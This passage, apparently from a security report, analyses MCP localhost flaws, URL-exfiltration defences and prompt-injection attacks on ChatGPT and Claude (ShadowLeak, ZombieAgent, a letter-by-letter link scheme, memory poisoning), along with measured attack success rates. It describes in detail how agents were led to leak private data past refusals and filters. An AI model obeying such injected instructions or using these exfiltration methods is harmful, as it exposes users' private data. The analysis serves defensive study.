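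Some developers may not have realised they were running the Inspector. Lumelsky pointed out that developers who followed the official Python toolkit's quickstart guide ran a development command that automatically started the proxy in the background.

#### Who found it

Tenable reported the flaw first. According to the timeline in its *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, Tenable asked Anthropic for a security contact on 6 March 2025. Anthropic wanted the report to go through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform whose policies conflicted with Tenable's, so the two companies discussed disclosure terms for almost three weeks. Tenable sent the details on 26 March.

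Oligo reported the flaw to Anthropic on 18 April, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. Oligo acknowledged the earlier report in its post of 27 June but did not name Tenable. Tenable published its account on 9 July and complained that some of the publicity had left it out. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in its security advisory database, credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Oligo's main contribution was to show how the flaw could be combined with 0.0.0.0.

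Anthropic confirmed the fix on 13 June, eleven weeks after receiving the details. OSV, an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-49596* (2025). GitLab's figure of 9.6 comes from an older version of the same scoring system.

#### What version 0.14.1 changed

The proxy now creates a session token when it starts and refuses requests without it. It listens only on localhost and accepts requests only from the origin of its own interface. The Inspector prints a link containing the token, so the developer logs in by opening the link. This takes almost no effort, which weakens the usual reason for leaving out a login.

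Listening on localhost blocks connections from other machines, and the Origin check blocks requests from websites. The token blocks both, along with other programs on the same computer that can't obtain it. Developers can still switch authentication off with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

The update protected only people who installed it. Lumelsky warned that some projects keep their own copy of the Inspector, which developers can easily miss when they update the main installation.

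Later in 2025, Anthropic fixed another route to the proxy in version 0.16.6 of the Inspector. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package*, an untrusted MCP server could return a crafted web address that ran a script inside the Inspector's own interface. Checking for outside origins would not have blocked the script, because it ran in the page that the proxy trusted. In January 2026, a different tool, MCPJam inspector, turned out to have an exposed endpoint that let an attacker run code, according to OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026).

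### The MCP toolkits

The Inspector was one program, but most developers build MCP servers with an official toolkit for their programming language, and a toolkit's defaults carry over into everything built with it. The June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required the Origin check, but the toolkits took between six months and more than a year to meet this requirement.

The maintainers published advisories for the TypeScript and Python toolkits on 2 December 2025. Both toolkits could block DNS rebinding, but the protection was off by default. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), a TypeScript server was exposed if it ran on localhost, accepted web requests, required no authentication and had the protection off. A hostile page could then use the server's tools and read its data as if it were the user. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) rates the flaw 7.6 and classes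 it as an insecure default.

TypeScript version 1.24.0 turned the protection on for servers that developers create with the toolkit's helper function and bind to localhost. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), Python version 1.23.0 did the same for servers built with FastMCP, the toolkit's simpler interface, if their host setting is "localhost" or 127.0.0.1. Upgrading alone did not protect servers assembled from lower-level parts, so their developers had to add the check themselves.

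Version 1.4.0 of the Go toolkit extended the check to any request that arrives over localhost, even if the server also listens on other interfaces. The release notes reproduced by NewReleases list this as a behaviour change that developers can temporarily switch off. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), did not appear until 1 April 2026.

The Java SDK's advisory followed a week later. According to its text in Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*, versions before 1.0.0 did not check the Origin header, "in violation of the MCP specification". Servers built with Spring AI were safe because that framework has its own Origin check. Version 1.0.0 still had another flaw that allowed every origin to read its replies. OSV's *CVE-2026-34237* lists 1.0.1 among the versions that fixed this.

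The Rust toolkit added a Host check on 9 April 2026. The Ruby toolkit had neither a Host nor an Origin check until version 0.23.0. DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026) dates the Ruby advisory to 30 July, almost eight months after the first two advisories. By then, the person who reported the Ruby flaw could cite six other MCP toolkits that already had the protection.

MCP Toolbox for Databases, a separate MCP project, left the gap open by default. From version 0.25.0, it let users specify permitted hosts. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624*, it still accepted all hosts and origins unless configured otherwise, to avoid breaking existing installations, and printed a warning at startup. A strict default can cut off a server that people reach under another name. But a warning protects only users who read it and act on it, and an attack on an unprotected server gives its owner no obvious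 sign that anything is wrong.

### What a Host check can and cannot stop

A DNS-rebound request still carries the attacker's domain in its Host header, so the server can block it by checking that header against a list of allowed names. For a service on port 3000, Doussot recommended accepting only `localhost:3000` and `127.0.0.1:3000`, plus other loopback addresses if the installation needs them.

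OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026), the advisory for the Rust toolkit, notes that the browser cannot forge the header. If the page used the name "localhost" instead, the browser would treat the service as a different origin and stop the page from reading its replies, which rebinding is meant to allow.

CORS does not prevent DNS rebinding attacks, because after rebinding the browser treats the page's requests as same-origin and skips the CORS permission check. The Ruby toolkit already checked several other headers, including Content-Type, but a malicious page could set all of them correctly after rebinding.

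A Host check does not, however, stop a page that skips rebinding and sends its request straight to 127.0.0.1, because the Host header is then correct. According to an advisory in the GCVE database for dynoxide, a program affected by the Rust flaw, its developers added an Origin check for this reason.

Version 1.4.0 of the Go toolkit had only the first check. It stopped DNS rebinding but still accepted some direct requests from other websites, and these could run tools on a server without authentication. Lê Minh Quân reported the gap, and version 1.4.1 added a configurable Origin check and stricter rules on the type of data a request may contain, according to OSV's *GHSA-89xv-2j6f-qhc8* (2026). That advisory came out on 19 March, about two weeks before the one on rebinding. A developer who followed only the later advisory would have installed version 1.4.0 and missed the changes in 1.4.1.

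The specification calls for an Origin check to prevent rebinding, but the Rust toolkit's maintainers fixed rebinding with a Host check and left the Origin check for later. A server can detect a rebound request by checking either header, but it needs the Origin header to detect a request that a web page sends directly. A server without authentication therefore needs the Origin check even if its Host check is perfect.

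The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to label each request with custom headers, so that network equipment can route it without reading the contents. A server that insists on these headers should also be harder to attack directly from a web page, apparently as a side effect, because browsers let a page send them to another origin only with the server's consent. However, servers may still accept older clients that omit the version header. The new headers do not hinder DNS rebinding, because the browser then treats the server as the page's own site and lets the page send them.

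Old code can also bypass a toolkit's new checks. The Python toolkit had a deprecated WebSocket option, never part of the MCP specification, that accepted connections without checking either header. Version 1.28.1 added checks in July 2026 but left them off by default, so upgrading alone gives no protection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) adds that permission prompts, which Chrome and some other browsers now show before a public page connects to a local address, do not replace checks on the server.

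### Servers with no port to attack

None of the toolkit flaws affected servers that communicate over standard input and output, because they have no port for a browser to connect to.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends this arrangement for local servers. If a developer needs web requests instead, it advises requiring a token or using a restricted channel such as a Unix domain socket. Programs on the same machine open such a socket through the file system rather than a network port. Either measure would have prevented the toolkit attacks, even without a Host check.

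Using standard input and output protects only the connection that uses it. MCP Inspector's proxy started servers that communicated this way, but the proxy itself accepted instructions over the network, so a web page could choose the command it ran. An agent that has read a malicious page can also misuse a server over standard input and output, because the requests still come from the program the server is designed to accept them from.

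## Restricting agents to addresses already known, 2025 to 2026

Lists of approved domains still allowed data leaks because outsiders could read data sent to hosts that a company trusted. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began checking whether the exact address in an agent's web request existed before the model received any private data, rather than whether the site was trusted.

An address that existed before the agent read any private data cannot contain that data, whoever owns the server. Suppose an agent has read a user's email and then opens a newspaper article whose address has been public for a week. The newspaper's log records the request, but nothing in the address came from the email. If a hostile page gets the model to add the user's name to the end of the address, the result is a new address, and the software can refuse it without judging the site or the request. The software only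 has to compare two strings of characters, so the page's wording cannot affect the check.

The test limits what a model can send after an attacker has manipulated it, but does nothing to prevent the manipulation. Its effectiveness depends on which addresses count as known.

### Anthropic's web fetch rule

Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers in September 2025. Claude picks a page, and Anthropic's servers retrieve it, but only if the address has already appeared in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, an address counts if it came from a user message, from a tool that the developer's own software runs, or from an earlier search or fetch. Claude cannot fetch an address that it composed itself. It also cannot fetch one that came from the containers where Anthropic runs code for it, presumably because a program could otherwise assemble an address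 from private data and print it into the conversation.

Anthropic warned that some risk remained, and advised developers not to use the tool where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. Developers can turn the tool off, restrict it to approved domains or cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default.

Willison (2025) liked the idea of enforcing such a rule in the software around the model, and thought the ban on addresses that Claude constructs itself gave the most protection. But he saw a weakness in the words "user messages". To a developer, a user message is a block of text that a program sends to Claude, and many programs paste in other material, such as an email that the user wants summarised. The fetch tool cannot distinguish this material from what the user typed, so an address in a stranger's email counts as one that the user supplied. Results from the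 developer's tools can also contain strangers' text.

Claude isn't allowed to add anything to the address, so the stranger still can't collect data in the simplest way. But the stranger can supply many finished addresses, and Claude's choice among them reveals information. Researchers used this method against ChatGPT in the same month.

### ShadowLeak

OpenAI already checked the addresses of images in ChatGPT, but in June 2025 the security company Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could open. Deep Research, which OpenAI had launched that February, spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and documents before writing a report. Users could also connect it to their Gmail accounts.

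Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that needed one email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to research their recent mail, it also read the attacker's email. It then found an employee's name and home address in another message and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a URL that contained both.

The agent refused direct requests, and when it met a suspicious address, it tried searching for the address instead of opening it. Radware kept rewriting the email until the model encoded the personal details before the request was made. The part of the system that made the request then received only a harmless-looking string. This version of the email worked every time in repeated tests.

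Radware had got past the model's tendency to refuse and some restrictions that, by its account, behaved inconsistently. Encoding would not have helped against an exact comparison of addresses, because an address with a name added to it is new whether or not the name is encoded.

The request also left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's network monitoring could not detect it and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Radware suggested that companies strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, though it thought this much less effective than continuously comparing the agent's actions with what the user had asked for. Radware had an interest in that conclusion because it was recruiting customers for a product to protect agents. Since the request was made inside OpenAI, that was the obvious place for a check.

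Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September.

### ZombieAgent

After the earlier attacks, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from modifying web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open an address only in the exact form it had received, and refused to add parameters even when told to. This restriction was similar to Anthropic's rule. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around OpenAI's restriction.

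The attacker's email now contained a complete address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the private text. Radware supplied a separate set of addresses for each position in the text so that the server could put the characters back in order. ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rule because it never built or changed an address. The rule was based on the assumption that an unmodified address carries no private data. That is true of a single address, but ChatGPT's choice among several dozen revealed a character of the text each time.

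Radware found a similar oversight in ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connectors, the links to outside services such as Gmail. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connector, but it could read memory first and then use a connector. Radware shared a file that planted a standing instruction in memory to read a particular email and follow the instructions in it. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each message, even in new chats. In another version, ChatGPT collected contacts from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent them the same hostile email.

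OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the report. According to a news article, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT stopped opening links that came from emails unless they were in a well-known public index.

Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. The press release quoted one of its vice presidents as saying that attackers were already exploiting the lack of visibility into such agents (Radware, 2026). The release's legal notice lists that remark among its "forward-looking statements", and Radware's technical report describes only the company's own tests.

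### OpenAI's index of public addresses

Later that month OpenAI explained its new check in more detail. A crawler, a program that browses the web and records the pages it finds, builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to open a page or load an image, the software looks for the complete address in that index. If the address is there, the agent can load it automatically. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

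The crawler must be independent of ChatGPT conversations. If it also collected addresses from them, an address containing a user's secret could enter the index and pass the check the next time. The match must be exact because a known address with one altered parameter may carry private data. Exact matching also removes much of the danger from redirects. To make a reputable site forward private data, an attacker must first put that data in the site's address, which then no longer matches.

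OpenAI promises only to stop the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". A user who clicks through the warning can still leak data. The check also doesn't establish that a page's content is safe, so the agent may follow hostile instructions on a public page.

OpenAI also reasons from likelihood, saying that an address already on the public web is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. Some public addresses, such as live password-reset links, do contain secrets. If an agent requests one, the site's owner learns that someone opened the link but nothing else about the conversation.

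Under OpenAI's check, an attacker must publish a page and wait for the crawler to find it. This is not very hard, but it is more work than under Anthropic's rule, which accepts any address that has appeared in the conversation. OpenAI described the design in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger, reviewing the paper on Embrace The Red, notes that it identifies the remaining gap itself, which is that an attacker can assign one public page to each letter.

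Rehberger had described that trick in 2023. He thinks a reasonably large blog probably has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could assign meanings to thousands of pages. As he understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat. That seems reasonable if the user typed the address, but less so if they pasted in someone else's text.

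### How much a choice of address can reveal

Even with exact matching, an agent can leak information through its choice of address. If it may open any of *N* addresses and the attacker can see which one it opens, the choice reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, the maximum is about 5.2 bits, enough to identify one letter or digit.

If the agent makes *k* fetches, there are *N* × *N* × … × *N* (*k* times) possible sequences, which gives the limit for the whole session:

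total leak ≤ *k* × log₂ *N* bits

The agent can also choose to fetch nothing, so *N* should strictly be one larger. For 36 addresses, this adds less than 0.05 bits.

Restricting a model to known addresses greatly reduces how much data each request can leak, compared with letting the model write its own addresses. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If a model could fill 200 of those characters with any letters and digits, one request could carry more than 1,000 bits. If it could choose only from 36 fixed addresses, leaking the same amount would take 200 requests.

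The number of fetches matters more than the number of addresses, because the information each fetch can reveal grows only with the logarithm of the number of addresses. The table shows the fewest fetches that could reveal a random six-digit login code, which holds about 20 bits, and a random 128-bit key of the sort programs use as passwords.

| Permitted addresses | Most bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for a 128-bit key |
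|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 128 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| 360 | 8.5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 12.0 | 2 | 11 |

An attacker who goes from 36 pages to 4,096 must publish more than a hundred times as many pages to get a little over twice as much data from each fetch. Capping the number of fetches directly limits the total leak. With 36 pages and a cap of ten fetches, a session can leak at most 52 bits through the choice of page, so most of a long key stays secret.

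A cap does not protect short secrets. Four fetches can leak a login code, and one can leak a yes-or-no fact such as whether the user is looking for another job. The formula also leaves out anything the timing of the requests reveals. A cap is therefore a good defence for passwords and documents but a poor one for the small personal facts that chatbots tend to remember.

Developers can set such a cap in Anthropic's tool. Failed fetches count towards it, as they should, since even a failed request can leak data.

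### Caching and repeat visits

Rehberger proposed two ways to make the letter-by-letter attack harder. OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that repeat requests in that time would not reach the attacker's server, or forbid the agent from visiting the same full address twice in a session.

With exactly 36 pages, this would significantly limit the attacker. The agent could no longer spell a word with a repeated letter by opening that letter's page twice. Even by opening every page in a carefully chosen order, it could reveal only about 140 bits in the session. If the requests arrived out of order, another difficulty Rehberger mentions, the attacker would learn only which pages the agent had opened, which is at most 36 bits.

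A ban on repeats would only slightly reduce how much the early fetches could leak, lowering the limit over the first ten from 51.7 bits to 49.7. ZombieAgent had also shown how to avoid repeats by using a different address for the same letter in each position. To do that under OpenAI's check, an attacker would need a few hundred pages in the index instead of 36. Rehberger expected limited leaks to continue, and he had not recently tested whether OpenAI already had a similar restriction.

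Anthropic's fetch tool already stores copies of pages, but for speed, not security. The Japanese edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says newer versions let developers bypass these copies, and recommends doing so only when the user asks for fresh content or the source changes quickly.

Rehberger also worried that some teams at OpenAI would not use the check. The ShadowLeak flaw had already given grounds for this worry. When Radware reported it, an agent that could read people's email was opening addresses without the restrictions that OpenAI applied to images. The Codex leak of April 2026 may have been another case.

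### Links inside fetched pages

In July 2026 Ayush Paul, a developer, showed that Anthropic's rule also had a gap. He tested the ordinary Claude assistant, which adds a short summary of the user's recent conversations to every new chat and can search the full history. It could also open web pages, so it had all three parts of the lethal trifecta without the user installing anything.

Paul (2026) recounts in *The Memory Heist* that he first asked Claude to open an address on his own server that contained his name. The tool refused, as Anthropic intended. But he knew that Claude could move from page to page by itself, and he worked out that the tool also accepted any address linked from a page it had already fetched, and a website's owner chooses those links.

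Paul made a page with a link for every letter. When Claude followed a link, Paul's server generated another page with links for every possible next letter. Claude could spell out a name by following links, and the server recorded each step. Spelling "ayush-paul" took ten fetches.

On most websites, the links on a page exist independently of the user's data, and Anthropic had treated links on fetched pages that way. But the server for Paul's site wrote each new page after learning the letters so far, so the address containing his full name existed only because Claude had already revealed nearly all of it.

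OpenAI's index should have stopped this version, because a crawler would not normally have recorded thousands of pages that didn't exist until someone requested them. Rehberger's ban on repeat visits would have made no difference, because each address included all the letters from the previous ones, so Claude never needed to open the same address twice.

Paul still had to get Claude to cooperate in a normal conversation, and crude instructions failed. He disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check that asked AI assistants to identify their users. Willison (2026) adds that the site showed this check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person viewing the page would have been less likely to notice anything wrong. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home town, and the conversation on his screen looked ordinary. Home towns are a common answer to account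 security questions.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no reward. It then removed Claude's ability to follow links in fetched pages. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, this prevents the attack "for now".

Anthropic's documentation had listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses since September 2025, when Willison quoted it. He tried the consumer app that month and concluded that nobody could use the tool to steal data, because Claude could not open addresses it had made up. In January 2026, Radware published evidence that an agent can leak data without making up addresses. Anyone who combined the documentation with Radware's evidence could have predicted Paul's result, and someone at Anthropic seems to have done so.

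It is less clear whether the developers' version changed too. In August 2026 the Japanese documentation still said that Claude could fetch addresses from earlier fetch results. The translation may have been out of date, or Anthropic may have changed only its own assistant. Developers who connect the tool to private data would be wise to assume that it can still fetch these addresses until they have checked.

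### What the restriction costs

People reach many web pages by following links, such as the entries in a manual's table of contents or a news story's link to the report it cites. Claude now has to find such pages through a search, or the user has to paste in the address.

Search will often be enough to find the address an agent needs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can search for a page that the user names without giving its address, then fetch the result. Search will work less well for a page published an hour ago, a document shared by private link, or the fourth page of a long forum discussion, because a search engine may not return them.

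OpenAI's check has trouble with the same kinds of page, though the user can sometimes approve one. This option makes the check more convenient, but people may learn to click through the warnings, which was OpenAI's own objection to strict allowlists. OpenAI's post includes no figure for how often the check interrupts people opening harmless pages, so it is hard to say how serious this is.

Anthropic could have kept link-following and limited the number of fetches instead, but I doubt this would have been enough. Paul's pages offered 27 links each, one for every letter and one for a hyphen, so five fetches can distinguish more than 14 million possibilities, which is enough to identify someone's home town. A site's owner can also put far more than 27 links on a page, so a limit low enough to protect a fact like that would also interfere with ordinary reading.

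For an assistant that brings a summary of the user's life into every chat, removing the links therefore looks like the right decision. It makes much less sense for an agent that has no private data and only reads public documentation, where the restriction is just as limiting but protects very little. A more precise rule would let an agent follow links freely until private data enters the conversation, so the software would have to track where its data came from. The rule would also have to cover data present from the start, such as Claude's memory summary. OpenAI's separation of memory and connectors failed because it applied in only one order.

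## Measuring silent leakage: the February 2026 experiment and later evidence

Researchers who attack a product usually stop once they have extracted data. This shows that the product can leak, but not how often a manipulated agent would leak data or how much a given defence would help. In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan and colleagues at eBay tried to measure both by counting the requests that reached an attacker's server. Most earlier tests had judged the text of an agent's answers instead.

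### The eBay experiment

The team built a test agent and ran it entirely on their own equipment. The agent fetched web pages automatically and used qwen2.5:7b, a small model that Alibaba released for public download in 2024. The team put a made-up secret directly in the model's context. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained instructions to send the secret to the attacker's server, presented as a routine technical step.

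The team varied where the instruction appeared, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the whole secret in one request or in pieces across several. The instruction was in the page's title, its body, the text of a link, or the metadata description, which browsers don't display. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs, and ran the agent another 120 times on harmless pages as a control.

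In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent contacted the attacker's server, which Lan and colleagues count as a leak. In 95% of those runs the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a check of the answers alone would have missed about 400 leaks. The researchers give formulas for their other measures but don't explain how they decided that an answer looked harmless.

Redirects made almost no difference. The agent contacted the server in 213 of the 240 runs that used them and 210 of the 240 that did not. The position of the instruction hardly mattered either when the agent had to send only one request. Instructions in the title, body or link text worked every time, and those in the metadata description worked in 58 of 60 runs.

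None of the 120 control runs contacted the attacker's server. This result rules out some recording errors, but it was almost guaranteed, because the harmless pages did not contain the server's address and the agent would have had to invent it. The controls also don't measure how often the agent made unnecessary requests to other servers.

### Splitting a secret across requests

Some companies scan outgoing traffic for passwords and keys, and an attacker might try to evade the scan by having the agent send a secret in pieces. In the experiment, splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs (77%), compared with 238 of 240 when it had to send everything at once. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra step is another chance to fail.

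They report that, in return, splitting hides the secret better. They measure this with Leak@*k*, the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears in the agent's first *k* requests. Leak@1 was 0.967 when the agent sent the secret whole and 0.263 when it split the secret, a drop of 73%.

The measure, as defined, can't support that conclusion. It counts even a fragment of the secret, so a split secret should still count. A low score would mean that the first request contained no part of the secret, which is a failed attack rather than a concealed one. If the team searched for the complete secret instead, the drop does show concealment, but the published definition is wrong.

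A second sign that something is wrong with these figures is that the paper reports a lower Leak@3 than Leak@1 for split secrets (0.158 versus 0.263). This is impossible under the definition, because the first three requests include the first one. At least one of the two numbers must measure something else.

A request can reach the attacker's server without containing the secret, which also affects the headline result. When the agent sent the secret whole, the first request contained it in 232 of 240 runs, so the counts of contacts and leaks nearly agree. When the agent split the secret, 185 runs contacted the server, but only 63 had any recorded part of the secret in the first request. Lan and colleagues define a "completion rate", the share of runs in which every piece arrives, but they don't report it. There is therefore good evidence that splitting makes the attack less reliable, but the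 paper doesn't show how often an attacker would have recovered a whole secret.

### The defence tests

The team then tested each defence in 30 runs of the simplest version of the attack, with the instruction in the body of the page, no redirects and one request. A run counts as an attempt if the agent tried to contact the attacker's server, whether or not the defence stopped it.

| Defence | How it worked | Attempts | Leaks |
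|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | Told the model to treat web content as data and obey only the user | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters | Marked fetched text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | Both of the above | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Refused every domain except four | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | Refused numerical addresses, certain domain endings and certain words in the path | 83.3% | 0% |
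| Keyword filter | Refused addresses containing terms such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | Refused long, random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All combined | | 0% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that defences in the prompt offer limited protection and that network controls work much better. The comparison between the warning and the allowlist supports this. With the warning in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model still followed the page's instructions in 20 of 30 runs. Adding delimiters reduced this to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. With the allowlist, the model tried to leak the secret in every run, but the software blocked every attempt.

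But this was an easy test for the allowlist, because the team deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no company would approve. The result shows only that the software could compare domain names. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not cover attacks through an approved domain, which is how Salesforce, Superhuman and others leaked data.

The evidence for the other filters is weaker. "Redirect detection" refused numerical addresses, certain domain endings and certain words. It did not detect redirects, and this test didn't include any. One of the refused words was "collect", which appears in the path of the attacker's address in the paper's own examples. The attacker's domain was not numerical and did not have one of the listed endings, so that word was apparently the only thing the filter could detect, and an attacker would have no reason to use a word that the filter blocks.

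The keyword filter blocked seven attempts, and no request carrying the secret reached the server. In the other 23 runs the agent seems to have made no attempt, although without a defence it had tried every time. Lan and colleagues think the filter caught so few attempts because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret, but those requests would have passed the filter and reached the server.

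The model made no leak attempts in the runs with the entropy filter, so the experiment never tested the filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they describe no way for the model to have known the filter was there. A filter that inspects finished requests should not change whether a model tries to make one. Some other difference between these runs and the baseline more likely explains the lack of attempts.

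The entropy filter might well have failed if the agent had tried. Shannon entropy measures how varied the characters in a string are, and the filter refused values with more than 4.0 bits per character. The example key printed in the paper has 20 characters and an entropy of about 3.85, so it would have passed. A string of *n* characters cannot exceed log₂ *n* bits per character, so the filter could never have refused a value of 16 characters or fewer. The example key also contains two terms from the keyword filter's list, so that filter would catch it more easily than a real key made of random characters.

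Small samples are a further problem. If a defence lets through a share *p* of attacks, the chance of seeing no leaks in 30 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 9.5%. Zero leaks in 30 runs is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. This matters more for anything that depends on how the model behaves, such as the combined defences, than for the allowlist, because comparing domain names gives the same answer every time.

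### How far the results apply

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, so the agent did not have to find it. The system prompt contained little beyond the format for calling tools, and the software passed on the page's text without cleaning it. The team calls its success rates a lower bound because the hidden instructions were simple. But the other conditions made the attack easier, so the rates can't be a lower bound for real products, and the 88% describes only this agent under these conditions.

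The team tested only one model, partly because attacking commercial products might have broken their terms of service. It argued that better models could be more vulnerable, since they use tools more reliably and follow instructions, including an attacker's, more closely. This argument doesn't account for training that teaches a model whose instructions to follow, and tests of newer models now give some evidence of how much such training helps.

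### Success rates for newer models

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In these figures, attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can make more attempts. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

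Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did worse when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. VentureBeat reported that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

By September the figures were much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, taken from public competitions in which people tried to manipulate leading models. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files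 or making a payment.

Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Fable had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in this test. Anthropic's general safety filters did switch 23% of runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no clear difference to the success rate. Attacks on computer use succeeded most often, in 4.1% of cases after fifteen attempts. After the same number of attempts, attacks succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in 24% to 53% against most others.

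These results count against the idea that models must become easier to manipulate as they improve. But they measure resistance to attacks that already existed, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In July, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after fifteen attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September card, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also started testing with its general safety filters on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

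#### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against the newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The safeguards in this test were probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The figures below are for models that reason before they answer.

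| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

With its probes on, Fable 5.1 resisted almost 98% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 2.05% chance of success, an attacker making 200 attempts per scenario would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of them. The successes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios, so a user's risk depends heavily on the task, and the average understates the risk in the worst cases.

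Capability alone evidently doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. Fable 5.1 is the stronger model overall, but Sonnet 5 resisted the attacks far better here. That fits the worry that more capable models are easier to manipulate, but the Gray Swan benchmark suggests the opposite. Shade had also trained on older Claude models, and its attacks may transfer better to some successors than to others.

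Anthropic considers this test generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't usually know exactly what system they are facing and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But an attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims, and Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. A low success rate therefore protects an individual user more than it deters an attacker who will accept any victim.

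#### Agents that browse

The lowest published attack success rates are for browser agents. When Anthropic widened access to Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, it reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment had a success rate of 1.4% against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Decoder reported that, by July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios.

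That zero applied only with Anthropic's Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, Opus 5's rate was 3.7%, and the smaller Sonnet 5 did better at 0.93%. A developer who builds an agent on Opus 5 without equivalent protection should not expect a rate of zero.

The attacks may also have been out of date. For its September browser tests, Anthropic generated attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. If it tested Opus 5 the same way, the zero means that attacks designed for an earlier model no longer worked. Attacks designed for Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

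An injection test also misses attacks that don't need to persuade the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security used another extension in the same browser to make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real, so the other extension could fake one. The attack worked only if the user had installed that extension, but it used no hidden text, and a model that resisted every injection would have been just as exposed.

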